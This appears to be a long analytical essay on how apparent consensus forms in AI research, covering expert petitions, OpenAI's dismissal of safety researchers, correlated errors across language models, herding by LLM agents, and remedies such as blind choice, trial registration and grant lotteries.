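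In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 700 people had signed it at its launch, including Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The three lab leaders who had signed the 2023 statement did not sign this one. The signers were so varied that a bias common to one social group is unlikely to explain their agreement, though few of them had inside knowledge of the technology.

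Under the 2025 proposal, the prohibition would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. A government that adopted it would have to decide whether scientists had reached that consensus independently of one another. People on both sides would have a reason to influence how united scientists looked, because apparent consensus would help end the prohibition.

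The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accused Anthropic, which had supported "Pacing the Frontier", of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). Anyone could apply to sign on the website, so the total is hard to compare with the number of signatures on a list limited to frontier lab employees.

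Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI. They include Soares, who wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. This variety does not necessarily make their verdict more credible, because they could easily have reached it for different reasons. A safety researcher may object that Anthropic is racing, while an accelerationist may object that it wants regulation. Miriam Solomon objects to trusting a varied consensus because people can back the same conclusion for separate bad reasons, and her objection applies here. Some signers also lead AI companies with commercial interests. The first-day list included no current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, so the people best placed to check the charges either disagreed with them or kept quiet.

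Readers can check some of the charges themselves. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, and it has explained why. Whether that makes the company unsafe is a judgment, and a thousand signatures don't show how many signers examined Anthropic's reasons.

### Silence after the OpenAI dismissals

Outsiders also draw conclusions from what employees don't say. Silence from a lab's researchers is reassuring only if they would have spoken up about a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its staff reason to wonder whether speaking up was safe.

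The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, they published a letter to the company's safety bodies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three said they had acted properly. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was his communication with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

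OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publish the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The accounts could both be partly right, because a researcher can break a rule about confidential information while trying to make a model safer.

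All three researchers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Wang had added a comment calling for a real option to slow down. Signing is unlikely to have caused the dismissals, since OpenAI had endorsed the statement and its head of safety had signed too. The dismissals came from a dispute about sharing information with outsiders. Sharing information this way is riskier than signing a petition, but the public can learn much more from it.

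The fired researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). That fear could spread even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because it depends on what the remaining staff believe. Suppose five researchers would know if a new model had a serious hidden flaw, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If each researcher would go public about a flaw 30% of the time, independently of the others, and none raises false alarms, then hearing nothing from any of them should lower the outsider's estimate to 14%. If fear cuts each researcher's chance of going public to 5%, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

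Former employees can stay silent for other reasons. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI staff said the company had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. A count of public critics among those who left would have underestimated how many had doubts.

Speaking out can be better evidence when it requires a greater sacrifice, provided that the sacrifice deters people with weak concerns more than people with strong ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among the first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier". In September he resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). His resignation is stronger evidence of what he believes than his signature, because he gave up his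 job. But it is still one person's judgment, and it doesn't show how many of the colleagues who stayed agree with him.

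## Does asking the same AI models make people agree?

People can also agree because they asked the same adviser, even if they know nothing about each other. Analysts, paper reviewers and researchers now ask a handful of AI models many of their questions. If ten analysts ask one model whether a new training method works and all accept its answer, their reports will agree on that question even though none of them has read the others'. Ten people relying on one published paper would agree for the same reason, but readers can look up a paper. They may not know that an analyst got her opinion from a model, because she doesn't have to mention it.

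### A crowd that shares one AI

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared AI adviser to the standard theory. People choose in turn, as in the simple model. Some receive the same answer from one AI, and the others each have a private signal. Nobody can see who used the AI.

When AI users get the same answer, they are more likely to make identical choices, which Wang calls the echo-herding effect. But people who know this treat a run of identical choices as weaker evidence, so they may keep using their own signals for longer. Wang calls this the echo-discount effect. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether the AI is more accurate than a person's own signal.

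Suppose a private signal is right 70% of the time, the AI is right only 60% of the time, and half of people ask the AI instead of getting a private signal. Ann adopts. Bob asks the AI, which advises against adopting. He knows that Ann can't have asked it, because she would have got the same answer and rejected. She must have had a favourable private signal, which is more reliable than the AI's answer, so Bob adopts. He would also have adopted if the AI had been in favour, so others can't infer the AI's answer from his choice. If Bob has a private signal instead, he follows it, because Ann's choice is only 65% likely to be right.

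After two adoptions, the thing is 71% likely to be good, compared with 84.5% if nobody used the AI. A 71% chance is just high enough for Carol to ignore a bad signal, so a cascade begins. If 60% of people used the AI, two adoptions would make the thing only 68.5% likely to be good, and Carol would still follow her own signal. A third adoption would raise the figure to 73% and start the cascade. The discount delays the cascade by one person, but the cascade is still much less reliable than it would be without the AI.

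Wang finds that if people whose evidence is exactly balanced follow their own signals, echo-herding on a weak AI makes wrong cascades more likely overall, however few people use it. In another version of the standard model, which Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe, these people toss a coin. The standard chance of a wrong cascade is then 24.7% instead of 15.5%, and a small share of AI users lowers it. When Ann might have used the weak AI, Bob's own signal outweighs her choice, so he follows it instead of tossing a coin. Even in this version, echo-herding makes wrong cascades more likely overall once more than half of the people use the AI. Laboratory participants tend to favour their own signals, so the first, less comforting version is probably closer to how people behave.

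The effect is different when the AI is more accurate than people's private signals. Once Ann has adopted, everyone with a private signal copies her, but an AI user who gets an unfavourable answer will still reject, however many people have adopted. Others can infer the AI's answer from that rejection. If private signals are right 70% of the time and the AI more than 84.5% of the time, everyone follows the AI's answer from then on. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the crowd ends up wrong 10% of the time, whether a tenth of the people use it or nine tenths. This is better than the 15.5% without AI, but much worse than a large group could do by pooling its private signals.

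Between these cases, a more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely. When the AI's accuracy is just below 84.5%, people with their own signals can still overturn its answer after they learn it, but just above that they stop trying. In Wang's example, where one person in ten uses the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by 3.8 percentage points at that threshold. The AI's accuracy must rise by another 3.8 points to bring that chance back down to its earlier level.

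### How alike are different companies' models?

Wang's AI users all get the same answer, but real people can choose among several companies' models. That choice helps less than it might because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

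Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so the simulation doesn't show that shared mistakes caused all the rejections.

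*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, asking all three models is equivalent to getting about 1.2 independent opinions, while asking three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to getting 2.1. The comparison probably overstates how independent people's errors are, because unforeseeable events make all careful forecasters wrong together.

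A more direct test put the same questions to models and people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. The same measure for people was 5.8. The panel of models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

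Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such results depend on what one expects independent models to do. Suppose two students who never meet take a test that is half easy questions and half hard ones. Each gets 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, so each scores 50%. Someone who knew only their scores would expect them to both be right or both be wrong on half of the questions. They would actually do so on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), even though neither copied.

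Jo and colleagues reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, accounting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs were slightly less alike than expected by chance. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent.

Measured agreement also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no unusual agreement, because questions that all of these models failed looked simply hard. The similarity appeared when they added other companies' models, which could answer some of those questions. If all the models in a field are alike, researchers may therefore be unable to detect the similarity from the models' answers. In a second dataset, which included many openly available models, the models grouped by developer, and Jo and colleagues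 concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

Kohli had also accounted for question difficulty, which explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, whereas Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' mistakes. If people find a question easy but every model gets it wrong, Kohli's method counts this as a shared fault, while Jo and colleagues' method treats the question as hard.

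The format of a test can also change the result. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that some difficult science questions were failed by all 67 models when they had to write their own answers, but almost no questions were failed by every model when the same set was multiple-choice. With four options, at least one of 67 models will usually guess right.

When an outsider decides how far to trust a unanimous answer from several AI models, how often they are all wrong together matters more than why. Nine models that are all wrong mislead her equally whether they learned from the same data or the question was hard. The reason matters when she decides whom to ask next. If the models share a fault, someone trained differently may catch the mistake, but if the question is hard for everyone, a tenth opinion will probably be wrong too.

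### Do AI agents follow one another?

AI agents, programs that use a model to make decisions, could also herd, because they can see what other agents have done. In the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran a 2009 experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London. Participants traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and could see earlier trades and the current price.

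When the price reflected every trade, so that following one's signal was always best, the models followed theirs in 61% of decisions and people in 46%. When traders knew something had happened to the asset and the market wasn't sure, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and people in 51%. Across the two versions, the models traded the same way regardless of their signals in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people.

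Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but the models did it too often. In the second version, copying would have been more profitable in about a third of decisions, but the models never copied. Most of the models' explanations took no account of earlier trades. One agent with a bad signal bought at a price of 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, although the low price was a sign that others also had bad signals. When Hansen and Lee added to the prompt a statement of when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

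Hashemi, Ji and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 agents based on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some worlds, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had. When they saw these counts with the songs in random order, their recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent choices as people's downloads had in Music Lab. When the songs were sorted by popularity, the recommendations moved about four times as far.

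In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. The AI worlds showed no consistent improvement.

| | Hansen and Lee | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own evidence | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | Song titles, then the lyrics of four songs |
| Is there a right answer? | Yes, and agents earn money for it | No |
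| What agents see of others | Past trades and the price | Recommendations for each song |
| Length of the sequence | 8 decisions | 720 agents |

The price can't explain the difference, because the models still followed their signals more than 99% of the time when Hansen and Lee kept it fixed. The clarity of an agent's own evidence may be a better explanation. A trader with a 70% signal can calculate what the asset is worth, but an agent choosing songs can't calculate how much to trust its taste in lyrics. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, found the same pattern when they showed a model another agent's answer. When that answer was the model's own second choice, the model switched to it in 9% of cases on an easy science test, but in 61% and 69% on two sets of opinion questions. Popularity also determines which songs an agent reads, and an early advantage has much longer to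 grow in a line of 720 agents than in a line of eight.

The choice of models also matters. In the music experiment, models built to reason before answering strayed much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were sorted by popularity. Hashemi and colleagues caution that the comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs while the agents only read the lyrics.

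AI agents that never copy one another can still act alike because they run on the same model. In market simulations, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models traded more alike. This made the market safer when their shared reasoning was accurate and riskier when they had all received the same false information.

Acting alike also hurts agents when success depends on being different. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and the less crowded side won. A single agent with a stronger model had a small and uncertain advantage over ten with a weaker one. When six agents had the stronger model, they did worse than the other five. This pilot tested only one pair of models, so it shows that the advantage can reverse but not how often it does.

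### What AI does to the choice of research topics

Researchers now use AI to find papers and suggest projects. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (September 2026) had 1,000 AI agents choose what to read from the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles in the 2025 *American Economic Review*. The agents all used GPT-5.6 Sol and were divided into ten communities of 100. In five communities, each agent could see how many earlier members had chosen each paper.

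| | Agents choosing alone | Agents seeing earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that at least one of 500 agents chose | 90 | 73 |
| Papers receiving 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Seeing earlier choices narrowed the agents' reading, but their choices were already similar without that information. The 500 agents choosing alone left 24 papers unpicked, and every agent in both groups picked one particular paper. The two groups' rankings of the papers had a correlation of 0.95, so seeing earlier choices mostly concentrated attention on papers the model already favoured.

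Popularity could also override those preferences. Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five invented selections before any agent arrived. Agents then chose those papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% when the same papers started at zero. These agents could read every abstract, so the limited sampling in the music experiment isn't the only reason agents follow counts. As with the songs, there was no right answer and no stated measure of how reliable an agent's own judgment was.

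AI-generated ideas are narrow as well. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five language models in five different set-ups to produce 219,655 research ideas in 155 research areas. Each run started from five published papers and instructions to propose something new. They then converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how much the ideas differed.

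| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

Switching models helped only a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with people. Using a stronger model doesn't seem to solve the problem, since GPT-5.4, by far the best known of the five, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

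Some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. For the last two measures, the human papers were those that cited one of the starting papers, and a paper can cite another in passing while studying something different. Published papers have also had months of work, which could take them far from the original idea. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar habit in agents that ran whole projects. The agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had seen the same problem in trial runs and set aside 48 hours for exploration because of it.

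These experiments did not include people, and a scientist can reject an AI's suggestion. Chupilkin cites a 2026 study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues that links scientists' use of AI to a narrower range of topics. This link doesn't show that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists may use AI most in subjects that were already crowded. Methods in AI research had also narrowed well before these assistants existed.

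Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams to study when shared AI advice would hurt, in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. Each team's research strategy consists of many yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. A team can improve its strategy by changing a decision it understands, copying its most successful neighbour, or asking an AI about the computational decisions.

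If the AI gives every team the same advice, the community benefits only when computational decisions are largely separate from the teams' other decisions and teams use the AI in moderation. Otherwise the teams converge too early and do worse in the long run. For example, the best software for screening drug molecules may depend on how patients will take the drug, so a team that adopts the generally recommended software could be worse off. Having the AI pick at random among several good recommendations helped only under the same conditions.

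Advice that accounted for each team's other decisions kept the teams more varied and helped in a wider range of cases. To get such advice, real researchers would have to tell the AI about their circumstances, including practical knowledge that laboratories often don't write down.

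## How can a field keep its judgments independent?

One way to stop researchers converging too early is to give each team advice suited to its circumstances. Other remedies change what people can see when they decide, what they tell others afterwards, or who pays for work on unpopular ideas. Each remedy has drawbacks, which often fall on people who don't benefit from it.

### Making the first people choose blind

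In the simple model, a cascade starts because Carol can see what Ann and Bob did. The most direct remedy is to have a group of people decide before they can see anyone else's choice. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls such people guinea pigs and studies their use from the viewpoint of society and of a firm selling a product. He uses the idea to explain some promotions. For example, a software firm that offers many customers a free trial at once gets verdicts from people who haven't seen one another's.

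If private signals are right 70% of the time and eleven people choose without seeing each other's choices, the majority is right about 92% of the time. With twenty-one people, the majority is right about 97% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a cascade.

The eleven do worse because they can't learn from each other. Together they make 7.7 correct choices on average, compared with 8.8 if they had decided in turn and watched each other. But the twelfth person is right 92% of the time instead of 84%, and later people do slightly better still. After about a dozen more people have decided, the total number of correct choices matches what it would have been if everyone had decided in turn from the start. Twenty-one people deciding blind would lose more than twice as many correct choices as eleven do.

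Blind choice therefore suits a field in which thousands of people will eventually face the same decision better than it suits frontier labs. Only twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, so if the first eleven had written theirs without seeing one another's, almost nobody would have been left to benefit. Conferences such as ICML can use a version of blind choice because they control when reviewers see one another's reviews, but nobody can stop one lab from watching another's launches.

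*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a gentler method, in which a planner influences what newcomers try by choosing what to tell them about earlier results. This method also requires someone who controls the information.

### Does discussion spoil a group's estimate?

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, each alone at a computer. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, they saw the group's average answer for two questions, everyone's answers for another two, and no information about others' answers for the last two.

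Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much more alike, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, or outside it, while the students grew more confident.

Whether this counts as harm depends on who is using the estimates. If errors are squared, the following always holds:

average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of the estimates

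Suppose three analysts think a training method saves 10%, 20% and 30% of computing, and the truth is 26%. Their average is 20%, which has a squared error of 36. The analysts' individual squared errors average about 103, which is that 36 plus the variance of their answers, about 67. If they talk and all settle on 20%, the average individual error falls to 36, although the analyst who said 30% is now further from the truth. An outsider who planned to average their answers gains nothing, because the average is still 20%. She also loses a useful warning, because she no longer sees that their estimates ranged from 10% to 30%.

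A later experiment found that the group's average can improve too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes the study, which Becker published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them in networks of 40 to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar. After answering alone, participants saw the average answer of their direct contacts and could revise their answers twice. In half the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the others one randomly chosen person had many more than anyone else.

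| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker, equal contacts | Becker, one dominant person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Spread of answers | Much smaller | 43% smaller | 42% smaller |
| Error of the group's average | No significant change | 10% smaller | 43% smaller if the dominant person's first answer pulled towards the truth, 19% larger if it pulled away |

In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, accurate people changed their answers less than inaccurate ones, which drew the others towards them and improved the group's average. Control groups that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's did not improve their average, so revision alone can't explain the gain. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect an improvement like this. A dominant person made no reliable difference overall, since nobody could predict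 which way that person would pull the group.

Equal influence isn't always best, because the best arrangement depends on how the first guesses are spread. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. In the Zurich experiment, the true number of murders was 198, but the first guesses averaged 838 because a few students guessed far too high. When guesses are this lopsided, giving one random member extra influence can help, because that person is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. AI timelines can be lopsided in the same way, since a predicted date may be five years away or five hundred.

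The evidence suggests that talking helps the people who take part. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed 2,236 group answers from six experiments and found that people who revised their estimates usually became more accurate, often even when their group's average got worse. The main exception was groups that had a dominant member and whose average got worse, where members were about as likely to become less accurate as more accurate. Even the most accurate participants tended to improve.

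A researcher choosing a project should therefore talk to colleagues, while a funder who wants to learn from those colleagues should ask each of them before they talk. A group can do both if everyone writes down an estimate before the discussion and someone keeps those estimates. This takes a few minutes, but the estimates won't be very independent if the members have been reading one another's opinions for years.

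### Sharing reasons and failures

Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw everyone's answers or only the average. Reasons are more useful than extra conclusions because a listener can recognise a reason she has already heard. Ten colleagues who expect human-level AI by 2035 may have ten different arguments, or they may all rely on the same one. If all ten mention the same graph, the listener can count it once and check it herself.

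Failed experiments are the evidence researchers are least likely to see. Suppose a trial of a training method succeeds 70% of the time if the method is good and 30% if it isn't. Ten labs run the trial, and only the three that succeed publish. An outsider who starts with even odds and sees only the three successes will think the odds are about 13 to 1 in favour of the method. The full record of three successes and seven failures makes the odds about 30 to 1 against it.

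She could recover the full record just by knowing that ten labs had tried. Medicine uses this approach, requiring researchers to register many trials before they start. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after registration became standard. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

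A report of a failed trial is most useful when it explains how the researchers ran the trial. If DeepSeek had announced that its first trials of reinforcement learning failed but not that the models were small, it would have misled other researchers. Such details also help prevent the mistake in Zollman's models, in which a community gives up on a better treatment too soon.

AI labs have little reason to publish their failed trials. If a failed trial costs $20 million and four rivals are about to repeat it, a lab that publishes saves them up to $80 million and gains nothing itself. Funders and conferences could require university researchers to register large experiments, but they can't require this of labs. A government agency or a trusted evaluator could collect reports of labs' failed trials in confidence and publish only the totals, though it would have to rely on labs to report honestly.

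Safety results may be easier to share, because labs gain less by keeping them from rivals. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the findings.

### Paying for unpopular work

Funders can sustain rival approaches by spreading their grants. Suppose a funder supports 100 teams. The leading approach has a 70% chance of being sound, a rival has a 15% chance, and each team working on a sound approach has a 5% chance of proving it. If the two approaches are independent, the chance of at least one success depends on how the funder divides the teams between them.

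| Teams on the leading approach | Teams on the rival | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 69.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 71.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 69.5% |

Giving the rival a small share brings most of the benefit, and an even split loses that benefit. If the rival had only a 2% chance of being sound, even 20 teams would be too many. The funder therefore has to judge which unpopular ideas are plausible, and expert panels may be biased against such ideas. In an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, published in 2016, 142 reviewers each scored 15 randomly assigned medical research proposals. More novel proposals tended to get lower scores.

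A lottery limits this bias. A panel rejects the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest, so researchers gain less by following the panel's taste. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses this method for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. In a 2020 survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63% supported a lottery for these grants and 40% supported one for other kinds. The survey did not test whether lotteries lead to better research.

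A lottery also discards whatever the panel knows about the proposals that pass. In a 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Panels can therefore distinguish better proposals from worse ones to some extent, although citations partly measure popularity. Limiting the lottery to proposals near the cut-off would keep most of the panel's information, but it would do less to help ideas that the panel dislikes.

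Funders can also reduce the penalty for failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports scientists for years at a time and tolerates early failure. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited. The institute chose whom to support, so the groups may still have differed in ways the comparison didn't account for.

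A field can offer prizes for evidence against the prevailing view. In 2022 a group of AI researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. They accepted 11 tasks but awarded only the lowest tier of prize. When Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested larger models, performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks, and on six it fell at first and then recovered. The prize uncovered real weaknesses, but testing them on larger models strengthened the case for scaling. This kind of prize works best when anyone can check an entry by running it. A prize for essays on AI risk depends on judges, who may share the opinion the prize is meant to challenge.

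### The case against forced dissent

Sincere dissent probably guards against misleading agreement better than dissent on orders. In the simple model, a person who opposes every cascade is right 15.5% of the time, while one who follows her own signal is right 70% of the time. Someone ordered to disagree also gives observers no evidence, because he would have objected whatever he knew. People seem to sense this. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate.

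Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, work out how much dissent is useful. In one of their examples, a professor chooses between two kinds of economic theory to write about, and his student faces the same choice after seeing his. Each has a private signal, which can at most double the odds that the unfashionable kind is right. Suppose both start out 75% sure of the fashionable kind. Even the strongest signal would raise the professor's estimate for the unfashionable kind to only 40%, so if he cares about his own success, he ignores his signal and follows the fashion. If he cares only about his student's success, he should write the unfashionable paper when his signal is strong, even though he thinks it is probably wrong, because she can then combine what he learned with her own signal. Once the fashionable kind is more than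 80% likely to be right, even this professor should follow the fashion.

Useful dissent therefore depends on evidence, and some herding is efficient. Smith and colleagues also object to hiding early choices, since this deprives later people of information they could have used. They instead propose paying people whose choices the next person copies and charging the copiers, which they compare to academia rewarding authors for citations. However, citations are a poor guide to who deserves the reward in a field that follows fashion.

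Independent judgment also duplicates work. Eleven people deciding blind run seven or eight more trials than people in the simple model run, on average, before a cascade begins. Those extra trials are a small burden if each takes a student a week, but a very large one if each requires a large training run.

In a race, no single lab may want to pay to test a neglected method. Suppose the test costs $100 million and the method has a 5% chance of working. Success would be worth $1 billion to each of five labs, because rivals would copy the method within months. The test is worth $250 million on average to the five labs together but only $50 million to the one that runs it, so no lab runs it. The labs could split the cost, or a government could pay for the test and publish the result.

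A lab would have more reason to run the test alone if it could keep a success secret, but then the rest of the field would learn nothing. Rules that force labs to publish successes quickly would therefore discourage some of the experiments the field needs. Rules that make labs report failures carry less of this risk, because a lab that does so loses only the advantage it would gain from rivals repeating the work.
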